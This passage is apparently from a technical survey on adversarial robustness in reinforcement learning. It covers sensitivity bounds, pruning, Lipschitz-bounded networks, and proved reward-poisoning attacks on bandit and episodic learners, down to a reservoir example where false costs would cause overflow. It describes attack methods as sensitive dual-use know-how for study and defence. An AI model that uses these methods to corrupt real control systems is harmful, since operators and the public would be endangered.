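When an agent chooses among distinct actions, its network usually outputs a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities, treated as a vector, move at most half as far as the scores, so τ is at most √2/4, or about 0.35, times Kε. Multiplying the scores by 4 to make the agent's choices less random also raises the limit fourfold. In the paper's tests on CartPole, the measured sensitivity of such a policy reached 1.9996, just under the limit of 2.

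A designer can therefore calculate K from the weights, τ from K, and an upper bound on the value loss from τ. Making the actions more random or the network less sensitive lowers this bound, but either change can make the agent perform worse.

### Does pruning make a policy safer?

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computing time. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, proved a theorem about its effect on the ceiling. They replaced each spectral norm in the product with a larger quantity that is easier to analyse. It is the smaller of two numbers:

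- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights
- the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, with every weight counted as positive

Neither number can grow when a weight becomes zero, so pruning can only lower the product, here called K̃, and with it the ceiling on value loss. The theorem covers policies with Gaussian noise and softmax policies. (Its constant for softmax policies is 1/4, which should be √2/4. This changes the size of the ceiling but not the effect of pruning.)

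Pedley and colleagues conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust. Their theorem does not show this, because a network's true sensitivity can rise while the upper limit on it falls. A network with one input and two hidden units can compute

relu(x) − relu(x)

The output is always 0, so K is 0 and no false reading can affect it. Both layers have a Frobenius norm of √2, which makes K̃ equal to 2. Pruning the second output weight leaves relu(x), which raises K from 0 to 1 but lowers K̃ from 2 to 1.41. The theorem still holds because K is below K̃ in both networks, but the pruned network is easier to attack.

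Pruning can also raise the sensitivity of a useful network while lowering K̃, even with the common rule of removing the smallest weight. The network 10 relu(x) − 9 relu(x) has a sensitivity of 1. Removing the output weight of −9 raises the sensitivity to 10 but lowers K̃ from 19.0 to 14.1. Large weights that cancel each other make a network look more sensitive than it is, and pruning can break the cancellation.

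The ceiling is also vacuous at the settings Pedley and colleagues used. Their policies had σ = 0.1, with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.075 on the one-legged robot Hopper. The ceiling would fall below the largest possible loss only if K̃ were under 0.034. Such a policy would hardly react to its sensors, because moving an observation by a full unit would change the command by at most a third of the noise. The proof also uses the overall length of the change, while the tests limited the change to each reading separately. For the two-legged robot Walker2d, which has 17 readings, this difference raises the ceiling by a further factor of √17, or about 4.1.

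A second theorem bounds how far an attacked, pruned agent can fall short of a comparison policy. The bound is the sum of three terms: the unpruned agent's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost to pruning, and the upper bound on attack damage to the pruned agent. Pruning lowers the third term but can raise the second, so a moderate amount may work best. The theorem cannot determine that amount, because training continues between pruning steps and may enlarge the remaining weights.

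Pedley and colleagues looked for this optimum on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The policies had two hidden layers of 256 units and were trained with a smoothness penalty. Pruning began a quarter of the way through training. They compared four pruning methods under four attacks: random noise, the maximal action difference attack, Robust Sarsa, and an attack guided by the agent's own value estimates.

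They report up to 25% higher "certified" robustness while keeping at least 95% of the performance without attacks. The robustness figures are measured scores under the four attacks, not certificates. With magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, the average score under attack rose by 23% to 26% on each of the three robots, and the score without an attack stayed the same or improved. On Hopper, the gains were largest against the maximal action difference attack and Robust Sarsa, and smaller against the value-guided attack. None of the four attacks trains an attacker to plan ahead, unlike the director and actor attack.

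Results also differed widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On Walker2d, the worst of five runs scored between 22% and 68% of the unpruned baseline for three of the four methods. With random pruning, the worst run scored 111%, although the paper describes that method as the least reliable overall. The best amount of pruning also varied. On Hopper, it was 30% of the weights for magnitude pruning and 85% or 90% for the other methods. Pruning may well help a particular agent, but an engineer would have to test each pruned network across several training runs.

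### Networks with a built-in limit

A designer can choose layers that keep K below a set limit whatever the trained weights are, instead of calculating K after training. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) compared four ways of doing this in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer stretches its input. This is simple, but most directions shrink at each layer, so the whole network ends up much less sensitive than the limit allows. An almost orthogonal layer rescales its weights to reduce this shrinkage, and a Cayley layer preserves every distance exactly. The Sandwich layer limits a linear step, an activation and a second linear step together, so individual matrices can stretch their inputs as long as the combination does not.

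The first test was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. Ordinary networks learned a policy with sharp boundaries, where a tiny change in the measured position reverses the motor. A Sandwich network with a limit of 4 learned a smoother policy and performed almost as well without an attack, scoring −157 compared with −153 for the ordinary policy. The smoother policy could still hold the pendulum upright when the readings were delayed by 0.1 seconds or altered by an attack of size 0.11, but the ordinary policy could not. A limit of 3 was too strict and made the controller worse.

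The second test was Pong, where the best possible score is 21. Barbara and colleagues trained four agents of each type and looked for the smallest attack that made them lose on average.

| Network | Limit on K | Score without an attack | Smallest attack that beat the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None (measured K at least 738) | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | Lost without an attack |
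| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | More than 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Attack size is the overall length of the change to the image. With a proved limit of 10 on its sensitivity, the Sandwich network lost less than one point and withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary network could. The network using spectral normalisation with the same limit never learned to win, and its measured sensitivity was only 2.78, compared with 6.90 for the Sandwich network and 8.99 for the Cayley network. The Cayley network came closest to the limit but did worse than the Sandwich network, so the variety of policies that a type of layer can represent also matters.

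These results are the clearest support for designing security into the architecture, but they come from experiments with attacks that looked for the largest change in the network's output at each step. The theorem guarantees far less. For a softmax policy with K = 10 and γ = 0.99, the 2020 ceiling becomes vacuous at a change of about 0.003. Even if the attack sizes refer to pixel values from 0 to 255 and the limit on K to values from 0 to 1, that threshold would be only about 0.7, compared with more than 200 in the test. A planned attack might need less than 200, but these results don't show how much less.

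The guarantee also depends on the norm used to measure a change. All these layers limit sensitivity to the overall length of a change, while many attack models limit the change to each pixel or sensor. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari network, converting one limit to the other can weaken the guarantee by a factor of 168. In the Pong test, the Sandwich network's advantage was smaller, about 5.5 times, under the per-pixel measure. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) presents a network, SortRL, that avoids the conversion by limiting sensitivity to the largest change in any single input. SortRL was a response to smoothness penalties, which had struggled with changes greater than 5/255 in video games.

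### Training for smoothness

Smoothness training does not change the network's architecture. The penalty in SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their theorem, grows with the difference between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), where ŝ is the most disruptive observation in B(s). For a DQN, the penalty applies when an allowed change to the observation brings another action's rating close to or above that of the top-rated action.

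To calculate the penalty, the algorithm has to find the most disruptive observation for every state in a training batch. A gradient search looks for this observation but may miss it. Convex relaxation encloses the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape, which gives a true upper limit on how much those outputs can change. It also provides certificates for individual actions.

The table shows results for PPO with the gradient search. "Attacked in training" means the agent received altered observations in half of its training steps.

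| Robot | Agent | Score without an attack | Lowest score under five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| | Attacked in training | 174 | 42 |
| | Smoothness penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 914 |
| | Attacked in training | −11 | −12 |
| | Smoothness penalty | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| | Attacked in training | 234 | 98 |
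| | Smoothness penalty | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalty raised the lowest score under attack on all three robots and did not reduce the score when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times for each robot, and most of the resulting agents withstood attacks better than ordinary ones.

By contrast, training under attack prevented these agents from learning at all, although it worked for Chung and Zhang, who delayed their attacks. The attack on the robots was also poorly targeted, because it searched for observations to which the agent assigned a low value, which do not necessarily lead to harmful actions.

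The theorem uses the worst state anywhere, while the penalty based on it sums over the states in the training data. Pedley and colleagues narrow this gap with a version of the bound that replaces τ with an average of the largest possible shift in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state when not under attack, with later visits discounted. With the corrected constant of 20,000, a DQN whose action an attacker can switch in 0.1% of these visits loses at most 20 out of 200. The original theorem would give no information about such an agent. At 1%, the average version gives no information either.

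A low penalty is not a guarantee in either version, because the agent trains on a sample of states and a gradient search can underestimate the worst change. SA-PPO later failed against a stronger attack despite its penalty.

Smoothness can also conflict with good control. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that a single limit cannot suit every region of the input space, so a global one may rule out the best policy. The best policy for a pendulum, for example, reverses the motor abruptly. Local limits avoid this problem by allowing sharp changes where the task needs them. However, an attacker can then target those regions, so the designer has to know how much damage a wrong action would do there.

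Much of the recent interest in smooth policies has little to do with attackers. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoid robots penalised sensitivity mainly to stop jerky movements, and typically set the same limit for every direction of change. Setting different limits for different directions could also help security. A power company could limit its controller's reaction to exposed sensors in the field more tightly than its reaction to protected ones.

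### Width, depth and memory

The product of norms relates a network's depth to the limit on K, which is the kind of relationship Behzadan and Munir requested. Each added layer multiplies the limit by that layer's norm. Deeper networks are not necessarily more vulnerable, because a layer with a norm of 1 leaves the limit unchanged, and a layer with a larger norm may raise the limit without making the network more sensitive.

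Width affects the product indirectly, through the norms. A square layer that preserves every distance has a spectral norm of 1 at any width, but its Frobenius norm is the square root of its width, or 16 for a layer of 256 units. The other number in Pedley and colleagues' formula is about 13 for a typical layer of this kind. Their limit would therefore rise with width even if the true sensitivity did not, so it cannot show whether a wider network is easier to attack.

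The experiments described here do not establish the effect of network size either. Pedley and colleagues removed individual weights but kept width and depth fixed. They list convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers as open cases. Barbara and colleagues changed the type of layer and, for the pendulum, kept the number of parameters similar by giving the Sandwich networks 21 units per layer and the ordinary ones 32.

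Measurements from robot control suggest that the task can affect a policy's sensitivity more than the type of network does. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports sensitivities for a convolutional U-Net and two kinds of transformer. The policies learned by regression or by flow matching (which gradually turns random noise into an action) rather than from rewards. With regression, average sensitivity was 0.5 to 1.3 on a block-pushing task and 13 to 15 on a set of kitchen tasks. The architecture with the lowest sensitivity on the first task had the highest on the second, although the differences between architectures were mostly small compared with the variation within each one. There may therefore be no general ranking of architectures by safety.

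In recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, a false reading can also affect later actions. Suppose that an error in the memory is multiplied by a at each step, and that each altered observation adds an error of at most bε. If a is less than 1, the total error in the memory can build up to bε/(1 − a). With b = 1, this is 10ε for a = 0.9 and 100ε for a = 0.99. A network with a longer memory gives the attacker more time to build up an error. If a is 1 or more, this calculation provides no limit.

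The coupling bound still holds for such a network if τ covers every sequence of altered observations, not just the latest observation. The bound also applies to attackers who change their method over time, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state. But a long memory can make τ much larger.

Memory can also protect an agent. The proof that a best policy may not exist applies only to policies that use just the current observation, so Zhang and colleagues turned to agents with memory in 2021. A controller that stores the last few readings can detect a change that the plant could not have produced. The Lipschitz constant reflects memory only as another route for false readings, so a bound that also includes its benefit must account for the plant's normal behaviour.

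## How does exploration change the cost of corrupting a learner?

An attacker who corrupts rewards has to change them mainly when the learner tries an action the attacker does not want. A learner that rarely explores can therefore be misled with little corruption. Misleading one that keeps exploring takes more, but that learner gives up reward even when nobody attacks it. For simple decision problems, researchers have proved roughly how much corruption is needed and how much reward is lost. The theorems described here do not establish which way of exploring is safer for a deep network.

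### A problem with one state

A bandit is a decision problem with one state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of A actions and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the action. The attacker has no observation to falsify, so it corrupts the rewards.

Suppose a learner chooses between two pumps in each round. The reward is 1 if the chosen pump meets its flow target and 0 otherwise. Pump 1 meets its target in 50% of rounds and pump 2 in 20%, so the gap between their average rewards, Δ, is 0.3. Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best action, so each use of pump 2 adds 0.3 to the regret on average.

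In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees the learner's chosen action and its true reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attack cost is the sum of the sizes of these changes. The attacker wants the learner to choose a target action, here pump 2, in nearly every round.

To raise the rewards of pump 2, the attacker would have to change them in almost every round, because a successful attack makes the learner use pump 2 almost all the time. Lowering the rewards of pump 1 takes far fewer changes, because the learner hardly uses pump 1 once the attack works. An attacker who knew the gap could subtract slightly more than 0.3 each time. Jun and colleagues' attacker does not know the gap, so it subtracts just enough to keep pump 1's average below pump 2's by a safety margin, which shrinks as data accumulate.

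This attack controls every round in which an ε-greedy learner does not explore. The attacker cannot influence the learner's choice in exploratory rounds, and incurs a cost whenever that choice is pump 1. Jun and colleagues assumed a common schedule in which the exploration rate in round t is proportional to 1/t. The number of exploratory rounds over T rounds then grows only as log T, and so does the attack cost. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with two actions, the learner chose the worse action 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

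In the pump example, the exploration schedule greatly affects how often the learner tries the unwanted pump. Over ten million rounds, the learner tries it about 16 times if the exploration rate in round t is min(1, 2/t), and about 250,000 times if the rate is a constant 0.05. This calculation ignores noise and the learner's early mistakes.

| Exploration rate | Attack cost | Operator's loss under attack | Operator's loss without an attack |
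|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2/t) | 5 | 3,000,000 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 75,000 | 2,925,000 | 75,000 |

Under attack, the unwanted pump is pump 1, and the attacker needs 0.3 units of corruption each time the learner tries it. Without an attack, the learner tries pump 2 equally often, and the operator loses 0.3 units each time. With two actions, the operator's loss from exploration in normal operation therefore equals the corruption that exploration requires of an attacker, and the operator bears this loss even if no attacker exists. Even at the constant rate, each unit of corruption causes 39 units of loss.

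More exploration raises the cost of an attack like Jun and colleagues', in which the attacker strikes only when the learner tries an action the attacker doesn't want. It need not help against an attacker who strikes with a fixed probability. The 2021 study of corrupted rewards used the latter kind of attacker, so its finding that lower exploration rates were safer doesn't necessarily contradict Jun and colleagues' result.

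### Exploration that depends on the rewards

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", does not explore at random. It gives each action a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward so far + 3σ√(log t / N)

N is the number of times the learner has tried the action, and σ measures the noise in the rewards and is at most 0.5 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After a million rounds with σ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.56 for an action tried 100 times and 0.056 for one tried 10,000 times. An action's bonus grows slowly until the learner tries it again.

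The attacker can delay that moment by making the action's average very low. In a simulation by Jun and colleagues with ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse action in only 156 rounds without an attack, but in all but 2 rounds with one. They proved that the attack cost grows at most as log T, or as √log T if the attacker knows in advance how long learning will last.

The second figure is easy to check for the pumps. After the learner tries pump 1 once, that pump's bonus cannot exceed 3 × 0.5 × √16.1, or about 6, within ten million rounds. If the attacker reports the first reward as −6.5, the learner will not try pump 1 again in that time.

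Zuo (2020) showed in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that the attacker does not need to know the number of rounds, T. The attacker enlarges the safety margin exponentially each time the learner tries the unwanted action. The learner then tries it only about ½ log log T times, which is no more than 2 for ten million rounds, and the attack cost grows almost exactly as √log T. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can have a lower cost, apart from constants and a factor that grows extremely slowly. Zuo concludes that UCB is "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as ε-greedy.

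The expanded version of the paper, Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020, revised 2024), qualifies that view. It adds Thompson sampling, a randomised method that draws an estimate for each action from a bell curve around the action's average reward, then picks the action with the highest estimate. The curve narrows as the learner tries the action more often. Thompson sampling can also be corrupted at a cost that grows as √log T, while Zuo proved that attacks on ε-greedy with the 1/t schedule must cost at least order log T.

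The difference therefore depends on whether the learner uses past rewards to decide what to explore, and not on randomness alone. The ε-greedy schedule ignores the rewards, so the attacker has to keep corrupting the rewards from exploratory tries. UCB and Thompson sampling do use past rewards, so an attacker who corrupts them can almost stop the learner exploring an action.

The ranking holds when T is large enough, but the practical difference may be small. For ten million rounds, log T is about 16 and √log T is about 4, so their constant factors could matter more. Zuo's simulations, which used two actions with a gap of 1 and ran for a million rounds, show the influence of noise.

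| Noise, σ | Cost of the 2018 attack on UCB | Cost of Zuo's attack on UCB | Cost of Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

UCB takes less corruption to attack than Thompson sampling when there is little noise, and more when there is a lot. At the lowest noise level, the 2018 attack on UCB used more than 50 times as much corruption as Zuo's, so it was a poor guide to the minimum needed.

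*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) reports the same ranking for a different attack, in which the attacker edits a stored history of rewards before the learner uses it. With five actions, every attack succeeded, and the changes needed were less than 2% of the size of the original rewards for UCB, less than 5% for Thompson sampling and less than 10% for ε-greedy. These figures are upper bounds from one simulated problem, so they support the ranking only weakly.

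The attacks on UCB that need the least corruption also depend on unbounded rewards. If a pump's reward can only be 0 or 1, a simple range check would expose a corrupted reward of −6.5. Jun and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover bounded rewards.

### Why efficient learning makes corruption cheap

The link between exploration and attack cost extends beyond these three learners. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states a general result adapted from earlier work. If a learner's regret without an attack is R, some attack with a cost of order R makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to T. The reasoning has three steps.

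1. The attacker lowers the rewards of unwanted actions until the target action looks best.
2. The learner now appears to face a different bandit, in which the target action really is the best one. An efficient learner discovers this quickly and rarely tries anything else.
3. The attacker pays only for those rare tries.

The efficiency guarantee the operator wants therefore also limits the attack cost. Using a learner designed for rewards that change unpredictably over time does not help. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer any such learner whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, with an attack cost per round that also shrinks to zero.

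Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, extended the argument to problems with many states. Their learner acts in T episodes of H steps each, and its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker has chosen a target policy and can change both the learner's actions and the rewards it receives. Whenever the learner picks an action that the target policy would not pick, the attacker does two things:

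- replaces the action with the one the target policy would have picked, so that the system moves on as if the learner had obeyed
- reports a reward of 0

Changing the action matters because an action that departs from the target policy might otherwise lead to a better state, and the later rewards could outweigh the reward of 0. After the change, departing from the policy brings no later advantage. As long as the target policy's actions earn more than 0 on average, following it looks better at every step.

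The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment or of the learner's algorithm. Rangi and colleagues proved that the attack steers any order-optimal learner, meaning one whose regret over T episodes grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of altered actions and the total change in rewards also grow as √T. Over a million episodes, the attacker would interfere about 1,000 times, or once in every thousand episodes, if the remaining factors equaled 1, but they can be large. The upper bound on the interference rises with the length of an episode and is inversely proportional to the lowest average reward of any action in the target policy, so it is ten times as high when that reward is 0.1 as when it is 1.

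In some problems, the attacker must be able to change both rewards and actions. When rewards are bounded, an attacker who changes only one of them, and only when the learner deviates from the target policy, cannot impose some target policies. If rewards are unbounded, changing them is enough, again at an attack cost of order √T.

No attack can succeed against every order-optimal learner if its total corruption, C, grows more slowly than √T. Rangi and colleagues point to an existing algorithm whose regret is at most of order √T + C². When C grows that slowly, C² grows more slowly than T, and the learner still does well in most episodes. This lower bound applies to the most resistant learners, and others may require less corruption. In the one-state case, for example, the corruption needed to attack UCB grows only as √log T if rewards are unbounded.

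The theorem does not cover the original Atari DQN, because the DQN was not order-optimal. Its exploration rate never fell below 0.1, so its loss from exploration grew in proportion to time. The same kind of attack on it would therefore cost a constant amount per step, as in the pump example with a rate of 0.05. The cost of corrupting the DQN was higher partly because the DQN was less efficient.

### Learners built to tolerate corruption

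A learner can protect itself by waiting for more evidence than an attacker can fake. Wang and colleagues analysed a learner that uses every remaining action equally often and discards one only when its average falls below the best average by more than

2[√(L/N) + C/N]

Here N is the number of times the learner has tried each action, and C is the largest attack cost the learner should withstand. L is a logarithmic term equal to about 33 for two actions and ten million rounds. The first part of the formula allows for random variation. The second allows for an attacker who spends all of C on one action, which can shift that action's average by C/N.

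For the two pumps, the same rule with C = 0 discards pump 2 after about 1,460 uses of each pump, if the averages come out as expected. But an attacker could reverse the outcome by reporting 0 for every use of pump 1 and 1 for every use of pump 2. The learner would then permanently discard pump 1 after 132 uses of each, at a total cost to the attacker of about 170, and go on to lose 3 million.

With C = 1,000, the learner uses each pump about 10,600 times before it discards pump 2. This raises its loss without an attack from about 440 to 3,200, but an attacker who spends up to 1,000 has almost no chance of making it discard pump 1. The learner explores for longer, as it would with a constant exploration rate, but it eventually stops exploring. If the attacker spends more than the assumed budget, the guarantee no longer holds and the learner may keep losing in almost every round.

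Wang and colleagues proved that, with A actions, a learner of this type has a regret of at most order √(AT) + AC, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no learner can avoid the AC term. Suppose that only one of ten actions ever earns a reward, always 1, and that an attacker with a budget of 1,000 changes this reward to 0 the first 1,000 times the learner tries that action. Until the learner has tried at least half of the actions 1,000 times each, it may not have tried the good one often enough to see its reward, and by then it can have lost 4,000 in reward.

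An attacker who sees the learner's action before choosing what to corrupt has a large advantage. An attacker who must choose first has to corrupt the good action in every round to hide it, because the learner might pick it at any time. Picking actions at random is a good defence against this weaker attacker, whose corruption adds only order C to the regret, but it gives no protection against an attacker who sees the action. An intruder on the communication line between a plant and its controller could see the commands, so the stronger attacker is the safer assumption for such a system.

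The attacker's budget is often unknown. Wang and colleagues' learners for this case have a regret of at most order √(AT) + AC² or AC√T. With A = 2 actions and T = ten million rounds, and ignoring constants, AC² reaches T when the budget C is about 2,240, so the first bound is vacuous for any larger budget. The term is squared because a learner whose regret is √T without an attack must be vulnerable to an attack with a budget of about √T that causes a loss proportional to T. A bound of the form √T + C² allows a loss of that size, and a bound with a smaller power of C would rule it out. A learner that knows the budget avoids the squared term by accepting a larger loss from the start.

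Zuo took another approach to unknown budgets and gave up on efficiency. The learner takes each action other than the one it currently estimates to be best with a small constant probability, ρ. Zuo proved that as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than T, the learner eventually earns almost all of the possible reward, apart from the share lost to exploration.

Zuo tested this with the same averages as the two pumps, 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds with an attack budget of 1,000. The attacker changed pump 1's successes into failures. More exploration helped the learner find the better action sooner but reduced its later reward. After n tries of pump 1, the attacker can have lowered pump 1's observed average by at most 1,000/n, so that average overtakes pump 2's after about 3,333 tries.

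| Probability of using the lower-rated pump, ρ | Rounds until the learner prefers pump 1 | Loss without an attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 100,000 | 750 | 29,250 |
| 0.05 | 66,667 | 1,500 | 19,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,333 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 16,667 | 6,000 | 9,000 |

An exploration probability of 0.2 is the best of these four if an attack is certain, but it wastes thousands of units for little benefit if an attack is unlikely. The operator also has to consider how long the learner will run, because the loss from exploration keeps growing after the attacker's budget runs out.

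The choice between UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy matters less once a learner accounts for corruption. In *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) changed the distributions from which Thompson sampling draws its estimates, to make them harder to manipulate. They proved near-optimal regret under any attack strategy, whether or not the learner knows the attacker's budget. The weakness that Zuo found is therefore specific to standard Thompson sampling and does not apply to all exploration by random estimates.

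### From separate actions to function approximation

A bandit learner that keeps a separate average reward for each action does not generalise from one action to another. The next step towards a neural network is the linear bandit, in which d features describe each action and the average reward is a weighted sum of those features, so trying one action gives information about others.

Early bounds for learners that tolerate corruption multiplied the attacker's budget, C, by a term that grows with the number of rounds, T, while later bounds add the two. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) traces this change to work published in 2018 and 2019. If T is ten million and C is 1,000, C√T is about 3.2 million, while √T + C is about 4,200. For linear bandits, the best possible bound is of order d√T + dC, and a 2022 algorithm achieves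 it apart from logarithmic factors.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies a harder case, in which an opponent also chooses how the true rewards change. Standard algorithms for this case give extra weight to rewards from rare actions because they see them so seldom. A reward from an action with a probability of 0.01 can count 100 times, so an attacker who waits for such an action can multiply the effect of each unit of corruption by up to 100. In these algorithms, rare exploration helps the attacker in two ways, because there are fewer rewards to corrupt and each has more influence.

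Di and Gu's algorithm limits this influence by giving each action a weight that does not depend directly on how rarely the learner picks it. For A actions, its regret is at most of order √(dT log A) + dC, which matches the best known rate when there is no corruption. The learner must know the budget. The result extends to continuous actions, such as valve settings, but only by replacing them with a grid. The grid's size grows exponentially with d, so the algorithm is too slow in practice when there are many features.

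*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to deep reinforcement learning. It covers problems with many states and lets the learner estimate values with functions from a general class, which could include neural networks. The learner gives less weight to data from situations where its estimates are uncertain, because one false result could change its estimates most there.

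When the corruption budget C is known, the regret bound is the sum of a term that grows as √(DT) and a term of order D × C. D is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each value remains hard to predict from the earlier ones. It is about d for linear functions and d² for quadratic ones.

| Problem | Learner knows C? | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithms | Source |
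|---|---|---|---|
| A separate actions | Yes | √(AT) + AC | Wang and colleagues |
| A separate actions | No | √(AT) + AC², or AC√T | Wang and colleagues |
| Linear, with changing rewards | Yes | √(dT log A) + dC | Di and Gu |
| Episodes of H steps, general functions | Yes | √(THD log M) + DC, where M measures the size of the function class | Ye and colleagues |

D can be enormous even for a neural network with a single unit that computes relu(w · x − 0.9), where w and the observation x both have length 1. The output is zero unless x points within about 26 degrees of w, so data from all other directions reveal nothing about it. D is therefore at least as large as the number of directions that can all be more than 26 degrees from one another. For the 111 sensor readings of the Ant robot, that number is more than 10³⁹, so the bound is vacuous even without an attacker. A real robot visits only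 a tiny part of this space and may learn easily, but the theorem does not use that fact.

Newer work addresses smaller function classes or weaker attackers. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that Ye and colleagues' bound is loose even for generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum through a fixed curve, and uses the curve's shape to get a tighter bound. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) allows general function classes in problems without lasting states, but its attacker must choose in advance which rounds to corrupt.

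These budgets also fit false observations poorly. Ye and colleagues measure corruption by how much it changes the expected value of the next state, under the least favourable assignment of values to states. If the true next state is certain, changing a reading from 52.0 to 52.1 cm can count as much as changing it to 90, so a small perturbation budget ε does not make C small. If an attacker alters 20% of the observations, C grows in proportion to T and the bound gives no protection, even though the Atari agents recovered from attacks at that rate.

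None of these theorems compares ε-greedy with NoisyNet, but the bandit results suggest a reason to prefer ε-greedy when the attacker corrupts rewards. The ε-greedy schedule does not depend on rewards, while NoisyNet learns how much noise to use, so false rewards might cause NoisyNet to stop exploring. That would agree with one of the two conflicting Atari studies, but both studies altered observations, not rewards. A theorem for deep Q-networks would also have to account for the replay memory, which simple bandit learners lack.

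## When is it impossible to corrupt learning through the rewards?

If an attacker can change each reward only slightly, some wrong actions are impossible to teach, however many rewards the attacker changes. The largest safe change to a reward depends on how much better the right action is and how far ahead the agent looks. Researchers have proved such limits for agents that store their values in a table or estimate them from fixed features. The proofs do not extend to deep networks, whose features change during training.

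### A safe region

The attacks on bandits had a limit on their total corruption. Suppose instead that an attacker can change every reward throughout learning, but each by at most Δ.

1. Later rewards are discounted, so the attacker can change a policy's value by at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ).
2. This holds for every policy, so the best value available after any action also changes by at most Δ/(1 − γ).
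3. At worst, the best action loses this amount and a rival gains it. The best action therefore stays ahead if its lead, g, is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), which means that Δ is less than (1 − γ)g/2.

With a lead of 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent is safe only if Δ is below 0.005. For the water tank, γ is 0.9. At 58 cm, opening the valve loses one minute's reward, so shutting it has a lead of 1 and the safe limit is 0.05. At 50 cm, both actions have the same value, 10, so the slightest change in rewards can alter the agent's choice, but this does no harm.

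A limit on value loss avoids this problem. If the agent learns the policy that is best under fixed false rewards, those rewards can raise the new policy's apparent value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower the old policy's by at most the same amount. The value loss is therefore at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.005 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100, whatever the leads are.

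In a task with no fixed end, the attacker can always change a single choice once Δ exceeds g/2. The attacker adds Δ to the reward for the wrong action and subtracts Δ from all other rewards. Subtracting Δ from every reward would not affect any ranking, so the attack has the same effect as adding 2Δ to the wrong action's reward alone, and 2Δ is more than the lead g.

For a lead of 1 and γ = 0.99, the true threshold for changing one choice is between 0.005 and 0.5, depending on how long the consequences of an action last. If two actions lead permanently to separate parts of a plant, the attacker can favour one part at every later step, so anything above 0.005 is enough. If both actions lead to the same next state, the later changes cancel out and the attacker needs 0.5.

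### False costs at a reservoir

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, derived the same safe region with cyber-physical systems in mind. They studied Q-learning, the table-based method that DQN is based on, for an agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. Their attacker reports the same false cost each time a given state and action recur.

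Their example is a simplified hydroelectric reservoir with one valve that feeds a turbine. Negative costs represent income from electricity, and the discount factor is 0.8.

| Water level | Cost of shutting the valve | Cost of opening it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | −5 | Open |
| Medium | 6 | −10 | Open |
| Low | 0 | 0 | Shut |

The attacker wants the agent to shut the valve when the reservoir is full, so that the reservoir overflows. At that level, the total cost of opening the valve, including future costs, is 35.3 lower than that of shutting it. The safe limit is therefore 0.2 × 35.3/2, or about 3.53, and an attacker who can change each cost by at most 3.5 cannot succeed.

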